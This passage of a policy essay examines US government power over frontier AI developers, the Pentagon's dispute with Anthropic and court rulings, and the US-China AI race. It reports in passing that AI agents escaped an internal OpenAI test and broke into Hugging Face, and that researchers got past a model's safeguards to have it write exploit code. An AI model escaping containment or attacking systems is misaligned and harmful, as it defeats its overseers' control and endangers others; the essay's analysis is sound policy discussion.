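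The order covers only hacking ability. A model that was useless at breaking into computers but very good at helping someone make a biological virus wouldn't count as a covered model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests for biological dangers, but under separate agreements with the developers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that these are also voluntary.

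Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights interpreted this as ending the idea of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The center also pointed out that a government test for dangerous abilities is what such an agency would need.

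The clause only prevents agencies from using this section as their authority to require a license. It doesn't ban licensing altogether, and another part of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic under export law.

Trump probably couldn't have made the framework mandatory by himself. An executive order can't create powers that Congress hasn't granted, and an analysis of the order in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system that no statute authorized. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck went further, calling a voluntary arrangement "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". That seems right for a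 general system, but the June letter showed that officials can get much the same result one company at a time, at least until a court stops them.

The government can also influence AI companies by asking them to cooperate. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. It did this under pressure from the administration, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), and said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework was voluntary in name only.

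If so, it was a licensing system whose rules the public couldn't read. The administration finalized the framework in August but still hadn't published it on September 10, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House still hadn't released it, its main document on how it would examine AI models, when Trump wrote four days later about the government's tremendous power over AI companies. By October 13, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

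### The order against state laws

In December 2025, six months before the June order, Trump tried to reduce AI regulation by signing an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. His aim was preemption, which means federal law overriding state law on the same matter. But an executive order can't override state law by itself, so Trump needed the courts or Congress to do it.

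Neither had done so by June. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, while states including New York and California kept passing laws about frontier models. The administration had also sent Congress a preemption plan in March, but SecureWorld noted that it hadn't become law.

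Colorado's law covers fairness in decisions such as hiring and lending, so even a complete victory against it would leave the state laws on frontier models in place. California's, for example, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. There is no federal equivalent, so these state laws are the main binding rules in the United States written specifically for the most capable models. The December order was meant to discourage rules of this kind.

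States also have their own consumer protection laws and sometimes act faster than the federal government. On October 14, the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Stopping a dangerous release

Suppose an American company that hasn't joined the voluntary framework plans to release a new model on Friday. Its own tests show that an amateur could use the model to break into most hospital networks and that the safeguards against this often fail, but its managers decide to release it anyway.

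Officials would first have to find out about the tests. No federal law requires the company to disclose them, and a state might learn of them only when the company publishes its paperwork on release day. Suppose a worried employee sends the results to federal officials on Monday.

Prosecutors couldn't do much, because nobody has hacked a hospital yet and selling the model isn't a crime. The Pentagon could stop using the company's products that afternoon, but all the other customers could keep using them. Officials might be able to use the Defense Production Act to get the full test results, probably after a few weeks and some argument, but the act gives them no clear way to block the release.

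The FTC's chances would depend on what the company tells the public. If the company advertises the model as safe, the employee's documents might be enough for a judge to stop the release before Friday, though the FTC would have to move far faster than it did after July's attack, when it took twelve weeks to send subpoenas. If the company publishes its alarming results and releases the model anyway, it hasn't deceived anyone. The FTC would then have to argue that the release is unfair because criminals are likely to misuse the model, and that case could easily take months.

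An export letter could stop most AI releases within hours, since nearly every large AI company has foreign customers and can't easily separate them from its domestic ones. The company could ask a judge to suspend the letter and might well win on the legal arguments, but probably not within the first few days.

The letter would fail against a company that had prepared for it. If the company could check its customers' identities, it could release the model to Americans only, and an American criminal could then attack the hospitals. The company could also publish the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, for anyone to download. Export rules generally exempt published software and technology, so the company would have a good argument that the letter didn't apply. Once thousands of people had copies, a court win wouldn't help the government much.

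So the government could probably stop this release within a day if someone told it about the danger, officials chose to act, and the company sold access to its model in the usual way. That is considerable power, and people who say AI companies operate under no federal control are wrong. But that power depends heavily on luck and on one contested reading of export law.

It would also have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test, not a release. To prevent the attack, an official would have needed to know about the test while it was running and have the authority to stop it. No federal law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the test, and none clearly gave an official that authority.

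## Whether a president can be the guardrail: the dispute with Anthropic

The government's powers over AI companies are useful only if officials choose to use them well, so a lot depends on who does the choosing. Trump's answer was that a "STRONG AND SMART" president is the only control AI needs. As an argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A capable president will notice when an AI company is about to do something dangerous.
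2. The president has the legal means to stop the company.
3. The president will use those means in time, and will use them against the danger instead of for some other purpose.
4. So a country with a capable president needs no other guardrail.

A president can stop an ordinary commercial release, at least under a contested reading of export law. Beyond that, Trump offered one example, his claim to have stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes his promise that "we will continue to do so!"

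Trump didn't say what Amodei had been about to do. The administration had acted against Anthropic twice that year, first over the military's use of its models and then over a weakness in a model's safeguards. The disputes had little in common, and only the second was about a danger from AI.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her August 2026 ruling, mostly from undisputed facts.

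Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave other customers. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no person involved. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two bans.

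In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defense, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law wouldn't prevent it from using AI to assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

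The Pentagon's main objection was to letting a supplier decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that's true, the objection was reasonable, because a commander under attack shouldn't have to wait for a company's permission. An elected president also has a better claim than Amodei to decide how the country fights.

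A customer who can't agree on terms with a supplier can usually buy elsewhere. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on February 24 that he had many other suppliers. But he also gave the company until 5 pm on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security.

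### The supply-chain risk designation

At 3:47 pm on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defense.

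Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces, because it feared that enemies would tamper with military computer systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The secretary must first decide in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and must explain this to Congress. The second, section 4713 of the contracting laws, comes from a 2018 act on supply-chain security. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk"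 Designation* (2026) reproduces the appeals court's summary of how Hegseth applied it.

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a battle if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

But Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems, and it can't see what the military asks the model. The two limits were contract terms with no technical means of enforcement. By the summer, government lawyers had stopped defending the claim about mid-operation sabotage and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's AI.

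They fell back on a narrower worry, that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. That worry is reasonable with any AI supplier, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it and decides when to install it. It singled out Anthropic because it didn't trust the company. It pointed to the company's statements in the press, to an executive who had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, and to a 2025 episode in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic had helped fix the refusals, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the operation.

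This makes the designation a poor example for Trump. Anthropic wanted guardrails on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration punished it for refusing to remove them. The Pentagon may have been right that a company shouldn't set such limits. But the "bad" thing Hegseth acted against was a company's refusal to sign a contract, and none of his measures made anyone safer from AI.

### The rulings

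Anthropic filed two challenges on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. On March 26, Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders while the San Francisco case went on, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an open argument over contract terms isn't sabotage, so section 3252 didn't apply. Hegseth had declared that nothing less intrusive would work, but there was no sign that anyone had considered the alternatives. The government conceded that no law allowed him to forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose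 another supplier.

During that case, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract only to "stop public criticism of the President" would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. If a president can treat criticism as a security risk, companies have a strong reason to keep quiet about dangers the president doesn't want to hear about.

The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a "resounding victory for military readiness" in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military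 confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

On September 25, eleven days after Trump's posts, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao formed the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) quoted the phrase "ample support" from the ruling. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

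The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the judges' attitudes are harder to reconcile. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models and found none. The majority in Washington thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

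The Washington ruling helps Trump by confirming that his administration has the legal means to exclude an AI supplier from military work. It doesn't show that Anthropic was dangerous, because the judges were deciding whether Hegseth had enough grounds to act, which is a lower standard than whether he was right.

### The June ban

The export order of June 12 supports Trump's case much better. Anthropic had released two versions of one model three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organizations defending their software. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Fable 5's safeguards were very important for keeping the public from misusing that ability.

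Researchers at Amazon found a way around them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to shut off both versions. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban on foreign users also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. This may have kept some of the people best placed to fix the problem from working on it.

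This was an AI safety question by any normal definition. A safeguard on a powerful model had failed, and officials had to decide what to do before they knew how badly it had failed. If the technique had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do, a few days' delay might have let criminals or foreign spies break into many important systems.

It turned out to be much less serious, at least by Anthropic's account. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so a competitor or the government could have checked. It also wrote that the Commerce Department's testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

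Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The department restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and ended the ban four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had used the time to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

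Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. No federal law required any of this. The order therefore quickly got some real safety improvements from the company.

But it supports only part of Trump's argument. Amazon's researchers, not the government, noticed the problem, and the model had been on sale for three days by the time officials acted. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That was a far more serious failure, and there is no sign that Trump or anyone else in Washington knew about it while it was happening.

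### "Back on the right side"

By September, officials differed in their views of Anthropic. On September 2, Axios' Mike Allen asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick replied. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) called this a remarkable turnaround.

It lasted about a day. On September 3, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as Deccan Chronicle's *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks* (2026) reported. He was legally right, because Lin's ruling had left the section 4713 designation in place. But it's hard to see how the government could trust a company and also regard it as a likely saboteur. The contradiction already existed in April, when the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on an earlier Mythos model and, according to news reports,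 the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

Trump mocked Amodei in posts on September 14, and on September 29 he and Anthropic both signed a voluntary accord on AI. Anthropic's most obvious action between Lutnick's praise and Trump's attack was publishing Amodei's essay asking for slower development. This suggests officials were responding to the company's politics at least as much as to its models.

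Lutnick's phrase "They've done what we asked" could mean that Anthropic had fixed a safety problem or that it had become more obedient. Nobody outside the government can tell which, because there is no published standard the company had to meet.

### The case for discretion

There is a good case for leaving decisions to the president and the president's appointees, and it doesn't depend on how well they treated Anthropic.

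AI changes faster than Congress legislates. In June, officials received a report of a broken safeguard and imposed a ban within days of the model's release, then lifted it in stages as Anthropic made changes. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, boasted to Bloomberg that the department had done this "in just two weeks" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A detailed regulation would have been much harder to adjust.

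Presidents also answer to voters, unlike career regulators and the heads of AI companies. Many people would prefer that an elected official decide between a company's safety worries and the needs of an army at war. The decision may also involve secret intelligence, which a president can act on without publishing.

Standing rules also bring bureaucracy and waiting. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long lines. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries do well under safety regulation, and Amodei said he wanted "rules of the road" that would still allow models anyone can download.

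This shows that a president should have some discretion, but Trump's position requires discretion to be enough by itself. Most of its advantages would remain if Congress added rules. Aviation already combines the two. A new airliner needs government certification, and officials can also ground it in an emergency. In March 2019 Trump himself announced that the government was grounding the Boeing 737 Max, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Regulators had certified that plane, so rules can fail badly, but hardly anyone concluded that the government should abolish certification and rely on the president to identify unsafe airliners.

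### What goes wrong without rules

The case for discretion, at least as the administration practiced it, is weakest on expertise. The government has people who understand these models, including the Commerce Department's testers, but nothing required decision-makers to consult them first. Lin found that the Pentagon's whole assessment rested on a misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology, which the company could easily have cleared up if asked. Following a rule that required notice and a chance to reply would have taken a few days, and there was time, since Michael and Amodei had been emailing each other for three months.

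When the June ban ended, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a broken safeguard, and it asked for more predictability and for rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* similarly concluded that there is no set process for government approval of frontier models. The uncertainty also hurts customers. After the February posts, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

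The September ruling may make this worse. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argued that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court, so it isn't neutral. But a contractor that wants to keep limits on how the military uses its product now has good reason to worry.

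When a president uses power unpredictably, companies also have a reason to flatter him. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic with Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been threatened by Trump with life in prison. Meta also faced a major antitrust case that Trump might have been able to end. Zuckerberg tried to win Trump over, which Fortune called the "standard Trump playbook", but Anthropic didn't. A company that puts its effort into pleasing the president has less reason to put it into safety, and a president who enjoys being pleased may not notice if the company neglects safety.

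Courts can correct some of these mistakes, but slowly. Lin took four weeks to block the February orders and six months to reach a final decision. She could compare what Hegseth did with what Congress required because section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk and lists what the secretary must do first. When a law mostly leaves a decision to an official's judgment, a judge has much less to measure that decision against. No court ever ruled on the June export order.

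Another problem with Trump's claim is that even a skilled president leaves office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor could drop every arrangement he made with the AI companies on the first day, as he did with Joe Biden's order. James Madison warned in 1787 that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Trump's own view of Biden, whom he has spent years calling weak and unintelligent, supports Madison's point. If Trump is right about Biden, the United States went four years without the only guardrail he thinks AI needs, and voters could elect another president like that in November 2028.

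## The argument from competition with China

A person can want strict rules for AI and still oppose American ones if their main effect would be to let China build the most powerful systems first. Trump appealed to this worry twice in two days. ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reported that in Ireland on September 13 he said "we can put guardrails" but cared more about staying ahead. The next day he made the point more briefly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

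Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage over the others, and will keep it.
2. The United States leads.
3. Guardrails would slow American companies enough to cost them the lead.
4. China would not slow down in return.

This is a better argument than the one about a hoax, because it doesn't depend on AI being safe. But it holds only if all four premises are true. In that case, regulation would give up the American lead and still leave Americans exposed to the danger from Chinese AI.

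### What the winner would win

Trump usually describes the gains from leading in AI as economic. He has called AI the oil of the next 20 or 25 years and the greatest engine of development in history. Economic gains are a good reason to want AI soon, but they don't make coming second a disaster. A country that gets a useful model six months after its rival loses about six months of the benefits. Britain industrialized first, and the United States and Germany later grew rich using much the same machines.

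Being ahead could give a country a decisive advantage if AI speeds up AI research, which Amodei thinks has already begun to happen. Suppose one country is six months behind another on the same path, and the leader's AI becomes good enough to double the speed of the leader's research. Over the next six months, the leader does a year's worth of work and the follower does half a year's worth, so the gap grows from half a year's worth of research to a full year's worth. The follower then has the same AI, and the gap stops growing. The follower is still only six months behind on the calendar, but each month now contains twice as much progress.

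A lead of a few months can already matter a great deal in hacking. For example, a country with GPT-6.2 Astra could perhaps break into the networks of a country that had only the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to defend them.

The advantage would last only if the leader used it to stop the follower from catching up. In 1945, the United States became the only country with an atomic bomb. It didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Trump hasn't explained how the United States would use a lead in AI to make the victory permanent.

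This premise is also in tension with the rest of what Trump wrote that day. An AI system that could give one country lasting power over all the others would have to outperform whole armies and intelligence services. It's hard to believe in such a system and also think that anyone who worries about controlling it is spreading a hoax. If its makers couldn't control it, the country that built it first wouldn't have won anything. So the more power an AI system could give a country, the stronger the case for checking that the system follows instructions.

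### How far ahead the United States is

Most public estimates of the lead compare open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and build on it, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between the two kinds roughly measures the gap between the countries.

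Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot had published the model's weights on November 4.

Estimates of how far behind such models are vary. Using its own capability index, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at four months from January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's scores, puts it at 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public tests but 8 to 10 months on the private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see.

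The private tests are probably more reliable, because a developer can train a model on the questions in a public test, on purpose or by accident, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

The estimates also disagree about the trend, and they depend too much on method to show whether China is catching up. By one measure, the gap was widest, at almost ten months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and it has shrunk a lot since. By the other, the gap was smallest a month later, when DeepSeek released R1. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, found that V3 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a 100-point scale, about seven months after GPT-4o appeared.

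In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, called the story that "China will assuredly catch us in AI" too simple. He thinks companies with closed models could pull ahead in areas where they can learn directly from their users, and that revenue will matter more than technical ability in the long run.

Comparing open models with closed ones can understate or overstate the American lead. American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, such as the research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, so the lead may be larger than it appears. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

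Trump is right that the United States leads. The lead is between about two and ten months, which is less than "by a lot" suggests, though ten months is a long time in this industry.

Part of China's progress may also come from American work. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale" operations to steal American companies' best models. If Kratsios is right, a rule that made those companies guard their models better would protect the American lead. China would also advance faster when American companies did, and would have less to copy if they slowed down.

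### What guardrails would cost in time

Whether guardrails would end the American lead over China depends on what they require. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and a new law makes every company wait a month for tests before it releases a model. Researchers can keep working on the next model during that month, so the delays don't add up from one model to the next. The lead in released models falls from six months to five and stays there.

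A limit on the speed of research is different because its effect builds up over time. If American companies worked at three-quarters of their normal speed and Chinese companies didn't slow down, the United States would lose three months of its lead every year. A six-month lead would be gone in two years, or in six months under a full pause.

The third premise therefore holds for a long pause but not for something like Amodei's evaluators, who might not delay a company at all unless they found a problem. Trump's administration has itself accepted short delays. Its export order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June, and three months later Trump was still boasting about the American lead.

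Amodei argued that companies could use their lead over China to work on safety without China's agreement. The weakness in this argument is that nobody knows how long the lead is. If it is ten months, companies could use half of it for safety work and still be ahead, but if it is two months, they would have hardly any time to use. Amodei thought the research might need a year or two.

Altman answered on moral grounds that competition never justifies recklessness. That seems right, since a company that would do anything to stay ahead has no limits. But most of the dispute is about options between recklessness and a halt, and Altman's principle doesn't settle how much speed to give up for precautions.

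### Chip exports

America's lead over China depends on how fast both countries advance, and American officials have some control over China's pace. Companies need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run frontier models, and American companies design the best chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

Selling China better chips is hard to reconcile with the view that winning is everything. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The H200 wasn't Nvidia's best chip, but it was far better than what China could legally buy before. Almost a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, and he called this limit a "very firm line" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed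 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Supporters usually argue that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang argued for the sales, which would have earned Nvidia a lot of money. The policy doesn't seem to have worked very well. Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips instead, though he thought they were probably many years behind. With so few orders, the policy hasn't helped China much yet either.

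In November, however, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips going to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The rule is aimed at rented computing, because a Chinese company can train a model on chips that it doesn't own and that are outside China.

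Huang had lost his influence over the policy by then. He left as Nvidia's chief executive that month after admitting to an affair with a woman whom the US government was investigating on suspicion of working for a Chinese spy agency and helping to smuggle chips. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless". Members of Congress who favor a tougher line on China used the scandal to renew their push for stricter controls.

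Days after the new rule, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI. Export controls are a fairly robust form of regulation, and they fit his argument better than other forms because they slow China without slowing American research. Amodei has long wanted them to be stricter, and in January 2026 he compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Stricter controls fit his plan, because American companies could spend the time they add to the lead on safety. Someone who believes the race decides everything has even more reason than Amodei to want strict controls.

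### What Xi said, and what China does

Trump's evidence that China wouldn't slow down was an unsourced claim, reported by Stan, that Xi Jinping had "just announced" a hands-off policy on AI. But ten days after the posts, Xi publicly urged AI safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) also reported that he wanted AI to develop under human control.

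Trump may have been thinking of China's enthusiasm for using AI. In August 2025 the Chinese government published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). But a government can promote a technology and regulate it at the same time, as most governments do with cars.

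China already has binding rules on AI of a kind the United States lacks. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, pictures and video. Amendments to China's cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks.

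These rules show that Chinese officials are willing to make AI companies wait, but they show much less about whether China would slow down for safety. The 2023 measures require AI to reflect "core socialist values", and a large part of the assessment tests whether a model will produce politically unacceptable content. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they probably wouldn't have covered a Chinese version of OpenAI's July test, in which agents escaped from an internal experiment.

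China's official statements do cover the larger danger. In November 2023, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. A voluntary safety framework that Chinese authorities published in 2024 and updated in 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks. But such statements are weak evidence of China's intentions. China is behind the United States in AI and gains if the United States becomes more cautious, so Xi would have a reason to praise safeguards even if he intended to ignore them.

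A company's willingness to give up performance for safety is better evidence, and there is a little of it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only a small part of the gain. Once the weights are public, other people can also try to train the missing skills back in.

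China's response to the September calls for a slowdown was polite and noncommittal. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that each country saw the other as the problem. On September 28 China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators had been more suspicious in July. Asia Times (2026) reported that they thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI regardless.

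So the fourth premise is probably true if it means that China won't slow down just because American companies do. Nobody has tested whether China would slow down as part of a deal.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows why this difference matters. Each country either races or slows down, and each cell below gives the result's value to the United States and then to China. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

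| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **United States races** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. If China slows, the United States gets 7 by racing and 5 by slowing. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and better for China whatever the United States does. So both countries race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 5 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

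This table supports Trump on one point, since a country that slows down alone gets 0, the worst result in the game. But the United States would get 3 points more from an agreement than from the race, which is a strong reason to seek one.

A promise alone wouldn't be enough, because each side could gain 2 points by secretly breaking it. Suppose inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat, and both countries go back to racing when they do. A country that cheats then gets 2 points if caught and 7 if not, while an honest one gets 5, so cheating leaves a country worse off on average once the chance of getting caught is above 40 percent. If the cheat has already built up a head start by then, so that getting caught leaves it with 4 points instead of 2, the chance has to be above two in three. Inspections can therefore deter cheating without catching every case, but they have to be fast enough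 to prevent a head start.

AI development is hard to inspect because software is easy to hide. Chips and data centers would be easier to inspect, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and a data center with enough of them to train a frontier model uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. Better records of where chips go would help enforce an agreement as well as export controls.

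The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a country that races alone runs a serious risk of losing control of its AI, so that racing against a China that has slowed down is worth only 4 to the United States instead of 7, and likewise for China. Each country now does best by matching the other, slowing down if its rival slows down and racing if its rival races. Neither side wants to cheat, so each only needs to be confident that the other has really slowed down, which is much easier for diplomats to arrange.

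Trump could reply that the first table leaves out the American lead. If the United States expects to win, a race might be worth 6 to it and 0 to China. The United States should then refuse any agreement to slow down, however good the inspections, because 6 is more than 5. This is roughly what he told reporters on September 26: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

That conclusion depends heavily on the race being safe. Suppose the race carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that would make each country lose 20 points, and that slowing down together would avoid it. That risk lowers the race's average value to the United States by 2 points, to 4, so the agreement is again the better choice. Trump and Amodei could both accept this reasoning, but they would use very different numbers for the size of the lead, the value of winning and, above all, the chance of an accident.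 Trump's refusal to bargain makes sense only if the lead and the value of winning are large and the chance of an accident is small.

### "Globalist" control and the talks with Xi

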